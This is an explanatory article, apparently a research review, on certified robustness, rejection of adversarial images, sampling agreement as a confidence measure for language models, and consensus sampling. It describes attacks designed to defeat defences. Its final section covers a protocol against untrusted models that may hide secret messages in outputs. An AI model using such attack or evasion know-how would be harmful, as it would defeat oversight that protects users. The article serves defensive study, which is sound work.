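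Suppose there are 100 copies, α is 0.001 (0.1%), and only "cat" and "dog" receive votes. The leader needs at least 67 votes, because 100 tosses of a fair coin split 67 to 33 or more unevenly 0.09% of the time, and 66 to 34 or more unevenly 0.18% of the time. The required share falls to about 55% with 1,000 copies and 52% with 10,000. Like the test by Bakhshi Germi and colleagues, this one checks which label is ahead, not how closely the runs agree.

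The limit α applies to each submission. If the smoothed classifier would label an attacked picture correctly, an attacker who submits it five times has at most a 0.5% chance of ever getting a wrong label.

### From a vote share to a radius

Suppose a model labels a share p of the noisy copies of a photograph "cat". An attacker then changes the photograph by a distance r, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The distribution of noisy copies shifts by the same distance but still overlaps with the original distribution, which limits how much the share labeled "cat" can change.

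The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move, with "cat" on one side and "dog" on the other. Let Φ(z) be the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. The boundary must lie Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the original photograph, and the move brings the photograph r/σ standard deviations closer. The share of votes for "cat" is therefore at least

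Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

This stays above one half as long as r is less than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

For example, if "cat" gets 84% of the votes, the boundary is, in the worst case, about one standard deviation away, so R is about σ. If the runner-up's share is known to be at most q, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which equals R when q = 1 − p.

The proof holds for any network, even a random one, so a developer could leave dropout on. But dropout alone isn't enough for a guarantee. Noise on the pixels often turns a clean picture and its attacked version into similar noisy copies. Dropout leaves both pictures unchanged, so there is no mathematical guarantee that an attack won't switch every vote at once.

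The true share p is unknown. To certify a radius, Cohen and colleagues guess the winning label from a small first sample, then use n fresh copies to calculate a lower bound on p that holds with probability 1 − α. If all n copies get the guessed label, the bound is α^(1/n). The table uses 100 copies, α = 0.001 and σ = 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Votes for the leading label | Lower bound on its true share | Certified radius |
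|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 90 | 0.775 | 0.38 |
| 80 | 0.654 | 0.20 |
| 67 | 0.512 | 0.015 |

A picture that only just passes the voting test therefore has almost no certified protection. Adding copies increases the certified radius slowly, from 1.5σ when 100 copies vote unanimously to 3.8σ when 100,000 do.

Adding more noise raises the largest radius the system can certify but makes the pictures harder to recognise, even for a network trained on noisy pictures. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet with 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which took 110 seconds per picture. The last three columns give the share of pictures that the system labelled correctly and certified to at least the stated radius.

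| Noise level σ | Accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% |

An attack within a distance of 1.0 can change a thousand colour values by 8 each on the usual scale of 0 to 255. An attack limited to 8/255 per pixel can change all 150,528 colour values in an ImageNet picture, which is a distance of about 12. In a CIFAR-10 picture, which is much smaller, the same attack covers a distance of about 1.7. None of the noise levels the group tested certified more than 14% of CIFAR-10 pictures even to a distance of 1.5. Many of the attacks in the previous sections are therefore outside the guarantee.

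### What an abstention means

When the vote is too close, the system abstains, whether or not anyone has attacked the picture. Cohen and colleagues measured how often this happens on clean ImageNet pictures, with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001:

| Noisy copies | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

Going from 100 copies to 10,000 removed nearly all the abstentions, but more of the newly labeled pictures got wrong labels than right ones. Selective risk rose from 26% (23 of 88) to 30% (30 of 99). An operator who wants to avoid errors might therefore prefer the less certain vote with 100 copies, or require a larger share of the votes to agree.

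Abstention is also a poor way to detect attacks. If an attacker moves a picture well beyond its radius, the wrong label can win by a wide margin, and the system will return that label. An attacker who keeps the picture inside the radius can still split the votes almost evenly and force the system to abstain.

The formula for the vote share also shows how large a change the protection against forced rejections covers. For the picture whose 100 noisy copies all agreed, with a lower bound of 0.933 and σ = 0.5, the true vote share stays above 80% for changes up to 0.33. At that share, a vote of 100 copies fails the test less than once in a thousand tries. For changes between 0.33 and 0.75, an attacker may be able to cause frequent rejections but can't change the smoothed classifier's label.

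Abstentions can also make a defence look better than it is. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses smoothing to hide private information. In one of its experiments, an attacker tries to reconstruct the faces that a recognition network was trained on. The attacker submits an artificial face, changes it slightly, and uses any changes in the label to decide how to alter it next. Smoothing removes many of these label changes.

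In that experiment, Jin and colleagues made the system return the majority label for every query, however close the vote. With 100 noisy copies and σ = 0.05, the attack's success rate fell from 73% to 21%, while the system still labelled 98.4% of ordinary faces correctly. Because the system never abstained, the fall must come from the smoothing itself rather than from refusals to answer.

Tests with adversarial examples have the same problem if they count every rejection as a success, as the earlier comparison of thresholds did. A system that rejects 60% of attacked pictures, mislabels 30% and labels 10% correctly would then score 70%. Reporting the three percentages separately avoids this, as does a second test in which the system must always answer.

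Leaving out abstentions can also mislead. In another experiment, Jin and colleagues measured how well smoothing hides a patient's age from someone who knows the rest of the medical record and the model's prediction. This time they reported abstentions, because a record without a certificate has no radius, and omitting such records would overstate the guarantee. At the highest noise level, increasing the number of noisy copies from 1,000 to 5,000 reduced abstentions from 8.1% of records to 3.6% and raised accuracy from 82.0% to 84.2%.

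### Random sampling can miss a nearby boundary

Another way to test a prediction is to search for a small change to the input that alters the label. Random noise can miss such a change because a picture has thousands of dimensions, and the noise rarely points in the most harmful direction.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves it a total distance of about 5.5, but only about 0.1 in any one direction. Suppose a flat decision boundary is 0.3 away. The noise then pushes about one noisy copy in 740 across it, so ten noisy runs will all agree 99% of the time. But an attacker who follows the gradient can cross the boundary with a change of just over 0.3, about an eighteenth of the distance the noise moves the picture.

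Randomized smoothing accounts for this. A vote share of 99.87% gives a radius of three standard deviations, or 0.3, which is the true distance in this example. But establishing that share takes thousands of copies. If only ten copies are used and all agree, we can conclude at α = 0.001 only that the true share is above about 50%, which certifies a radius of almost zero.

### Rejecting everything near a boundary

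*Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) studies a rule that abstains whenever an image is within a set distance γ of the decision boundary. It starts with a network that is fairly robust because it was trained on attacked images. Most clean images should be far from such a network's boundaries, while most attacked images should have only just crossed one.

They prove how the rule trades errors on clean pictures for errors on attacked ones. Let F(z) be the share of clean pictures whose distance to the boundary is less than z, counting the distance as negative if the network mislabels the picture. Let ε be the largest change the attacker can make. The share of clean pictures that the system rejects or mislabels is F(γ). The share that an attacker can turn into accepted errors is at most

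F(ε − γ).

The second formula follows because the attacker has to push the picture across the boundary and then a further distance γ to leave the rejection zone. With ε = 8, an invented set of distances gives:

| Rejection distance γ | Clean pictures rejected or mislabelled | Pictures open to attack, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | F(0) = 13% | F(8) = 50% |
| 2 | F(2) = 19% | F(6) = 37% |
| 4 | F(4) = 27% | F(4) = 27% |

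In this example, a rejection distance of 2 lowers accuracy on clean pictures by six percentage points and the upper limit on successful attacks by 13. An operator who cares more about attacks can choose a larger distance.

Nobody can efficiently calculate the exact distance from an input to a deep network's decision boundary, so Laidlaw and Feizi estimate it by attacking every incoming picture. If the attack changes the label within distance γ, the boundary must be that close. If it fails, a better attack might have succeeded, so the formulas hold exactly only if the attack always finds a label change within γ when one exists.

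They also trained a network with an extra "abstain" label, which avoids the search. Its loss on an attacked picture is low if either the right label or "abstain" has a high probability. In tests on digits and CIFAR-10, it made fewer errors than the distance rule on both clean and attacked pictures. They suggest that a single distance may not suit all pictures, and that being near a boundary is not the only reason to abstain. For example, the trained network usually abstained on pure noise.

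### Consistent prediction-based rejection

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* develops the distance rule into a defence called consistent prediction-based rejection, or CPR:

1. Label the incoming picture.
2. Take several small gradient steps that make this label less likely, staying within a fixed limit on the change to each pixel.
3. Label the resulting picture.
4. If the two labels differ, reject the original picture. Otherwise return its label.

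On CIFAR-10, the search takes ten steps and can change each pixel by at most 0.0055, or about 1.4/255. The developers chose this limit so that the system rejects about 5% of the clean pictures it would have labelled correctly. The search needs ten runs and ten gradient calculations, and the labels need two more runs, so the check takes more computation than ten dropout runs. The search has no random element, so resubmitting a picture doesn't help an attacker.

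In the paper's loss function, mentioned earlier, a wrong label costs 1, and rejecting a picture that someone has changed by r costs

(1 − r/ε)^t,

where ε is the attacker's limit and t is a constant. Rejecting an unaltered picture therefore costs as much as mislabelling it, while rejecting a picture changed by the full amount costs nothing. With ε = 8/255 and t = 2, a rejection costs 0.56 if the change was 2/255 and 0.06 if it was 6/255. For each picture, the attacker causes either a wrong label or a rejection, whichever costs more, and the total robust loss is the average over all pictures.

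This loss is high for defences that rely on rejecting nearly everything. A method called CCAT rejected only 1.8% of clean digits and withstood attacks on 75.5% of digits when rejecting altered pictures was not penalised. But a change of at most 0.02 per pixel could make it reject 99.3% of the digits. Its loss was 0.25 when such rejections were not penalised and 0.96 with the formula above.

The tests used an attacker who knew about the search. To get a wrong label accepted, the attacker looked for a picture with a high probability of the same wrong label both before and after the defender's search. In other attacks, the attacker tried to cause rejections with small changes. An attack counted as successful if any of the methods worked.

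The table compares CPR with rejecting low softmax confidence. Both rules used networks trained in the same way to resist attacks, against the smaller pixel limit for each collection. Their thresholds were meant to reject 1% of correctly labelled clean pictures for the digits and 5% for the other collections. "Free" means that rejecting an altered picture carries no penalty, and "graded" uses the formula with t = 2.

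| Pictures | Pixel limit | Confidence, free | CPR, free | Confidence, graded | CPR, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.3 | 0.060 | 0.042 | 0.075 | 0.130 |
| Digits | 0.4 | 1.000 | 0.133 | 1.000 | 0.208 |
| House numbers | 8/255 | 0.471 | 0.380 | 0.475 | 0.390 |
| House numbers | 16/255 | 0.874 | 0.813 | 0.874 | 0.816 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.503 | 0.438 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 0.849 | 0.781 | 0.849 | 0.787 |

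CPR did better in every row when rejections carried no penalty, and the graded loss barely changed its results on house numbers and CIFAR-10. It did worse on digits at the smaller limit because it rejected many altered digits that the network could have labelled correctly. On CIFAR-10 the improvement was modest, and the system still failed on 43% of pictures at 8/255.

Attacks designed for CPR were stronger than standard ones. On pictures of house numbers, the system withstood the standard AutoAttack collection 71% of the time, but the best attack designed for CPR only 63% of the time. A better attack might lower these results further. CPR has no certificate, because the defender's search can miss a label change.

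### A strong detector implies a strong classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) provides a way to judge claims about any such detector. Tramèr calls a detector robust on a picture if it labels the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version changed by at most ε. He proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never abstains and labels the picture correctly after any change of at most ε/2.

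The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the incoming picture and return its label if it accepts.
2. If it rejects, search all pictures within ε/2 of the incoming one for a picture that it accepts.
3. Return the label of that picture.

Suppose an attacker has changed a cat photograph by at most ε/2. The search in step 2 must succeed, because the original photograph is within ε/2 of the attacked one and the detector accepts it. Any accepted picture the search finds is also within ε/2 of the attacked photograph, so it is within ε of the original. By assumption, the detector labels every accepted picture in that range "cat", so the classifier returns "cat".

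The same reasoning appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves a converse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust up to ε. The detector rejects a picture if any change of at most ε/2 would change its label. Rejection can therefore double the size of the changes that a system withstands, but it can't do much more.

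Neither construction is practical for a deep network, because searching every picture within a given distance is computationally intractable. A fast, robust detector could exist even if no fast classifier is equally robust. Tramèr still argues that strong detection claims should be surprising. The classifier built from a detector needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and the evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robustness more than a lack of computation. Nobody knew how to make a classifier more robust just by letting it compute for longer.

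His example is a detector claimed to be robust on 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255. That claim implies a classifier that is robust on 90% at 4/255, but the best classifier at the time reached about 79%. He examined 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. Later tests broke many of these detectors completely.

The results for CPR pass this check. When rejections carried no penalty, CPR was robust on 57% of CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255. This implies that a classifier exists that is robust on 57% at 4/255, which is well below 79%. The same test should be applied to an agreement check.

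### A certified rule for rejection

Tramèr's converse also shows how to turn randomized smoothing into a rejection rule with a guarantee. The system certifies a radius for every input image and answers only if the radius is at least ε/2. Suppose a clean cat image is accepted and correctly labeled, and an attacker changes it by less than ε. If the altered image is also accepted, the point halfway between the two images lies within both certified radii, so it must have the same label as each of them. The system therefore labels the altered image "cat" or rejects it, apart from the small chance that a certificate is wrong.

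The CIFAR-10 results from Cohen and colleagues give a rough estimate of the trade-off. With σ = 0.5, their system labelled 66% of clean pictures correctly. It certified 43% as correct with a radius of at least 0.5, and 22% with a radius of at least 1.0. A system that requires a radius of 0.5 would thus answer 43% of clean pictures correctly, and for those it would withstand changes of up to 1.0. Without rejection, only 22% have certified protection against changes of that size. The system with rejection would answer 23 percentage points fewer clean pictures correctly and would need 100,000 runs per picture.

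### A certificate for mild changes

Kalita and Singh offer a much cheaper certificate that covers only their six mild changes, such as a slight blur or rotation. It uses their result that a label can flip only if its margin, the gap between the two largest logits, is at most √2 times the displacement of the logits. The procedure is:

1. Apply the six changes to a set of calibration pictures, which need no labels.
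2. For each picture, multiply the largest of the six displacements by √2.
3. Use the conformal rule described earlier to choose a threshold that a new picture's value exceeds with probability at most β.
4. Run the network once on each new picture, and certify the picture if its margin is above the threshold.

The probability that the system certifies a picture and one of the six changes then flips its label is at most β. The system doesn't need to apply the changes to the new picture, so an operator could skip the agreement check for certified pictures and run it only on the others.

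Kalita and Singh tested the certificate in 84 evaluations of frozen networks, and the guarantee held in every one. With β = 5%, it certified 23% of pictures on average. Accuracy was 98.9% on certified pictures and 82.6% on the rest. The share certified ranged from 1.2% for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for vision transformers on STL-10, another collection of ordinary photographs.

The 5% limit applies to all pictures, not just the certified ones. If the system certifies only 1.2% of pictures, then at most 1.2% can be both certified and flipped, so the guarantee adds nothing. If it certifies 63.5%, the guarantee still allows up to 8% of certified pictures to flip (5/63.5). In practice, only 0.02% of all pictures on average were certified and then flipped, and the worst evaluation reached 0.3%.

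Like other conformal guarantees, this one can fail when the inputs change. When Kalita and Singh set the threshold on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, the system certified between 0.02% and 0.8% of damaged ones. None of those flipped, but certifying so few pictures is of little use.

The guarantee doesn't cover attacks, because an attacker isn't restricted to the six mild changes. The certificate depends only on the margin from a single run, so it may even favour attacked pictures, as softmax confidence does.

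## Does agreement among sampled answers work for language models?

An answer that a language model gives repeatedly is more likely to be right than one that changes from sample to sample. But this connection is weak on hard questions, and agreement is almost useless for finding errors that a model makes with high confidence. The probabilities from a single run often predict errors at least as well as agreement does.

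A language model draws each token, a word or part of a word, at random from a probability distribution. Every run uses the same full network, whereas dropout switches off different units each time. Disagreement among sampled answers therefore measures only how widely one network's probability is spread across answers. If nearly all the probability is on a wrong answer, the samples will agree on it.

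The operator can change how much the sampled answers vary by setting the temperature, T. The software divides the logits by T before applying softmax. If two one-token answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at T = 1, they have probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31 at T = 0.5, and the first answer's probability approaches 1 as T approaches 0. A threshold on agreement is therefore valid only at the temperature for which the operator tuned it.

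### Grouping answers by meaning

Wang's group introduced self-consistency, a majority vote over sampled answers, in 2023 to make models more accurate on reasoning problems. Other researchers later used the vote share as a measure of confidence. Counting votes is easy when the answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters. In free text, "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are different strings with the same meaning, so a literal count would treat them as disagreeing.

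Semantic entropy, which Kuhn's group proposed the same year, avoids this by first grouping the answers by meaning. It is the entropy of the groups' shares of the answers.

One way to group the answers is to have a second model check whether each of two answers implies the other. Another is to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and group nearby embeddings. If the grouping is too loose, it merges answers with different meanings and makes the model look more certain than it is.

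### Ten answers and a threshold

Suppose a system asks a model for the capital of Australia ten times and abstains if the entropy is above 0.5 nats. The answers are:

| Sampled answer | Times |
|---|---|
| Canberra | 5 |
| The capital is Canberra | 3 |
| It's Canberra, not Sydney | 1 |
| Sydney | 1 |

The answers have an entropy of 1.17 when the system counts them as four different strings, so it abstains. When it groups them by meaning, nine answers are "Canberra" and one is "Sydney". The semantic entropy is 0.33, so the system answers "Canberra".

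If the model had instead answered "Sydney" nine times and "Canberra" once, the entropy would be the same and the system would answer "Sydney". Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, use this case to motivate a correction. Their method lets each answer belong partly to both groups, which gives "Sydney" a weight of 0.87. The entropy, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is 0.55, which is below their threshold of 0.58, so the system would still answer. They then raise this score if the groups look fragile, for instance if the answers in the largest group differ widely from one another. The score rises to 0.62, and the system abstains.

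The correction multiplies the odds u/(1 − u) by a factor of at least 1, where u is the rescaled entropy. It does not depend on which city is right, so it could also reject a nine-to-one vote for Canberra. If all ten answers are "Sydney", u is 0, and multiplying the odds leaves it at 0. The method did well on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, where Karimi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.65 for the entropy of the token probabilities.

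### How well agreement predicts a right answer

Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, compared several confidence scores on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model. They measured agreement as the average similarity in meaning among five sampled answers. They calculated token probability by multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in one answer. They also asked the model to state its confidence as a number.

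In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 100 TriviaQA questions and measured how many of three extra samples agreed with the first answer. The table gives the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. SQuAD is a collection of questions about supplied passages.

| Study | Questions | Agreement | Token probability | Stated confidence |
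|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobelsberger and colleagues | SQuAD | 0.758 | 0.836 | 0.573 |
| Hobelsberger and colleagues | TriviaQA | 0.793 | 0.841 | 0.700 |
| Meyer and colleagues, first model | TriviaQA | 0.765 | – | 0.956 |
| Meyer and colleagues, second model | TriviaQA | 0.790 | – | 0.937 |

Agreement was clearly better than chance in every row, but another score always did better. The comparison with token probability is inexact because the two scores ranked different answers. On TriviaQA, 51% of the answers used for agreement were correct, compared with 61% of those used for token probability. Combining the two scores raised the AUROC only to 0.844 on SQuAD and left it at 0.841 on TriviaQA.

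The studies' results on stated confidence differ sharply. Llama 3.2 3B's stated confidence averaged 98.8% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, but it got 65% of them right. In the other study, the models' stated confidence was much better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but the models made only nine and eight errors, so those figures are imprecise. All the extra samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of the nine errors and two of the eight.

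Harder questions give a less favourable picture. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond, the science test mentioned earlier, which has four options per question, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness was positive in all twelve comparisons but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. The table gives results for GPQA-Diamond:

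| Model | Average agreement | Majority answer right | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Error rate on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 0.79 | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

The largest model's sampled answers agreed with each other most, but it was no more accurate than the mini version. A system that accepted only its high-agreement answers would be wrong almost as often as one that accepted all of them. Ding found a similar pattern in a smaller test of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.7 had an average agreement of 0.94, but 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6.

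Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini kept choosing the same content on only 35% of 48 questions, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. Shuffling the options between samples might reveal this kind of bias, which stays hidden when every sample uses the same order.

Agreement was more useful for saving computation. Stopping once the answers had reached a consensus cut the average number of samples from 50 to about 20, with the same error rate.

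### When agreement only repeats the token probability

For some questions, sampling adds no information. If the model answers with a single letter at T = 1, each letter's long-run vote share equals its softmax probability. Ten samples only roughly estimate that probability, which the first run already computed exactly.

Sampling can add information if the model reasons before it answers. Different chains of reasoning may lead to the same answer letter, and the letter's vote share estimates their total probability, which a single run doesn't provide. The same is true of free text, where one meaning can be worded in many ways. Even then, agreement may not be a better score than the model's own confidence. On 50 GPQA-Diamond questions, Ding found rank correlations with correctness of 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability the model gave to "True" when asked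 whether its answer was true. With so few questions, the differences could be due to chance.

### Confident errors that survive resampling

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats. They took each model's most likely answer and sampled 15 more at T = 0.5. If the first answer was wrong and all 15 had the same meaning, they called it a self-consistent error. They then measured how well several scores separated each kind of error from right answers, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two sets of questions:

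| Score | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier reading the model's internal values | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same, plus a second model's internal values | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The low numbers for semantic entropy are largely due to how self-consistent errors are defined. Such an error has zero entropy on the samples that define it, and no right answer can have lower entropy. The other rows are more informative because their scores don't depend on the samples and still did worse on self-consistent errors.

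Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. These errors stayed about as common or increased slightly as the models grew, while errors that varied between samples became much rarer. Checking agreement can therefore catch a smaller share of a larger model's errors.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a related kind of error, wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. They asked 22,267 factual questions, then sampled ten more answers to each question that produced such an error. At a temperature of 0.7, 68.4% of these errors persisted in Mistral-7B and 72.3% in Qwen3-8B. The right answer appeared in only about 7% of the new samples from Mistral-7B and about 6% of those from Qwen3-8B.

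They also tested whether agreement could separate 500 confident errors from 500 equally confident right answers:

| Score | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.535 | 0.516 |
| Average token probability | 0.661 | 0.723 |
| Entropy of the final token probabilities | 0.686 | 0.732 |

Agreement was close to chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Token probability did better, even though the test included only answers with high token probabilities. When the temperature was raised to 1, fewer than half of the errors persisted, but the AUROC of agreement rose only to 0.548 and 0.525, presumably because right answers also became less stable.

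Huang and colleagues blame post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that only continues text into an assistant. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on models before post-training and 0.51 afterwards. In one 8-billion-parameter Llama model that they followed through the process, the number of confident errors rose from 63 at the start to 258 after training on example conversations, 621 after preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 852 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The usual loss for preference training keeps rewarding a larger gap between the preferred answer and the rejected one, however large it already is. This can make the model more certain about facts it never learned.

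The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper gives conflicting counts. For Qwen3-8B, confident errors rise from 50 to 1,768 in one table and from 92 to 924 in another. Both increases are large, and Ding's results for the GPT-4.1 and Claude models also suggest that high agreement can occur without higher accuracy.

### Why wrong answers agree

Voting among sampled answers makes a model more accurate on a question only if the right answer is the model's most likely answer. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote is right about 25% of the time with 11 samples and about 7% with 51. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting reduced the accuracy of small models on most of the hard science problems it tested. Neither agreement nor token entropy could identify the problems on which voting would reduce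 accuracy.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, asked how much of the agreement on wrong answers such a preference explains. They call it a wrong consensus if the most common answer in a set of samples is wrong. Their test works as follows:

1. Take a set of samples with a wrong consensus and record its agreement.
2. From other sets of samples for the same question, estimate how often the model is right and how it divides its wrong answers.
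3. Simulate independent votes with those probabilities, and keep the simulated sets that also have a wrong consensus.
4. Divide the average agreement in the simulation by the average agreement observed.

If the observed agreement is 80% and the simulated agreement is 72%, a stable preference accounts for 0.9 of the observed agreement (72/80). For the GPT-4.1 models, using Ding's data, this ratio was 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME. For five open models that the team sampled itself, it was between 1.00 and 1.06 in all ten tests.

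The result for the open models should be expected, because samples drawn with the same prompt and settings are independent draws from one distribution, and a good estimate of that distribution must reproduce their agreement. But Ding's participants wrote their own prompts, and a model's preferred wrong answer may have changed with the wording. When Zhang and colleagues let the preference vary between sets, the simulation produced more than enough agreement to explain the gap on AIME. They don't claim to know where the preferences come from.

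Extra samples therefore give a more precise estimate of how often a model gives an answer, but they don't test whether that answer is right. In the groups of answers with the highest agreement, accuracy ranged from 42% to 83%, depending on the model and the test.

### Asking other models

Another model may tend to give a different answer. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compares answers from five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different developer. Let A be one minus the average similarity among a model's own answers, and B one minus the average similarity between its answers and those of the comparison models. The paper measures disagreement between models as B − A. If a model always answers "Sydney", the others answer "Canberra", and the two answers have a similarity of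 0.2, then A is 0, B is 0.8, and B − A is 0.8.

The total uncertainty is A + (B − A), which equals B. Consistency among one model's answers therefore lowers this score only if the other models' answers agree too. On ten tasks, including question answering, translation and summarising, the score worked better than A alone for ranking errors and deciding when to abstain. It used two answers from each of five models instead of ten from one, so the number of samples was the same. Disagreement between models was most informative where a model's own answers barely varied, and on tasks with a single right answer.

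As with separately trained image networks, this helps less the more often the models share their errors. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's self-consistent errors were also self-consistent errors of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Ding found much more overlap. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong on a GPQA-Diamond question, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, compared with 27% to 38% expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got the same 6 of 46 questions wrong.

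These findings are compatible. The 9.6% is a share of all the smaller model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions the larger model can answer. Ding counted only questions that both models got wrong, on a multiple-choice test with just three wrong options per question. A second model is a useful check, especially if it is stronger, but the two can still agree on a wrong answer. Some of the shared errors may come from mistakes in the answer key.

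### Abstaining, correcting and ranking are different tasks

Systems that act in several steps often use agreement to decide whether to replace an answer, not just whether to withhold it. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, distinguishes three things a confidence score might do: rank right answers above wrong ones, improve accuracy among the answers a system keeps, and lead to better answers. Success at the first two doesn't imply success at the third. If a system replaces some answers, its accuracy changes by

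(share of answers changed from wrong to right) − (share changed from right to wrong).

A score could flag every error perfectly and still leave accuracy unchanged, because each replacement might also be wrong.

Sethi observed nearly this result with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that had to complete household tasks in a text game. The system reworded each prompt three times and checked whether the model chose the same action. The average agreement over a task predicted success with an AUROC of 0.990. But the system completed the same 11 of 30 tasks as a model that acted on its first choice. In a longer test, both succeeded on the same 33 of 90 attempts, and the system with the check made 4.32 times as many model calls.

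Abstaining worked much better. On 236 arithmetic problems with four sampled answers each, the majority answer was right 83.5% of the time. On the 60% of problems where the samples agreed most, it was right about 97% of the time. Answering only those problems would therefore remove about 35 of the 39 errors but also withhold about 59 right answers.

A further experiment used a more capable model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 60 arithmetic problems. Three versions of the check never replaced an answer, so they provide no evidence on whether replacement would have helped. The model also made only four errors. Even if a check had repaired all four and harmed nothing, a standard two-sided test would have given a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold. Reaching significance would have taken at least six repairs and no harm. Sethi recommends reporting the number of initial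 errors and how often the check intervened.

### Consensus sampling

The methods above look for wrong answers. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, use agreement between models to avoid harmful outputs that inspection can't detect, such as a picture with a secret message hidden in its pixels. Their method needs *k* models that can compute the probability of any given output. The operator chooses *s*, the number of models assumed to be safe, and *R*, the maximum number of attempts:

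1. Pick one of the models at random and sample an output from it.
2. Have every model compute the probability that it would have produced that output.
3. Return the output with a probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest values divided by the average of all *k*.
4. If the output is not returned, start again. Abstain after *R* failed attempts.

If three models, two of which are assumed safe, assign probabilities of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 to an output, the system returns it with probability 0.125/0.15, or 83%. If the probabilities are 0.30, 0.001 and 0.001, the chance is only 1%, because just one model was likely to produce that output.

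In a single attempt, the probability of sampling and returning a particular output is the average of the *s* smallest probabilities that the models give it. This can't exceed the average probability that the *s* safest models give it, whichever models those are. So over *R* attempts, the risk of returning a harmful output is at most *R* times the average risk of those *s* models. For example, suppose there are three models, *s* is 2 and *R* is 10. If the two safest models each produce a harmful output once in a million samples, the risk is at most one in 100,000, even if an attacker controls the third.

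The operator needs to know only that at least *s* of the models are safe for the prompt, not which ones. If fewer are safe, the average includes an unsafe model and the limit may be too high to be useful. Setting *s* to 1 requires only one safe model, but then any single model can make the system abstain by giving every likely output a very low probability.

The system abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R, where R is the number of attempts and Z is the overlap between the models. Z is the average of the *s* smallest probabilities the models give an output, added up over all possible outputs. With ten attempts, the chance of abstaining is 11% if Z is 0.2 and 90% if Z is 0.01. Low overlap is the method's main practical problem, because two harmless language models can word a long answer in so many ways that they rarely give the same text similar probabilities. Kalai and colleagues mostly leave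 ways of increasing the overlap to future work.

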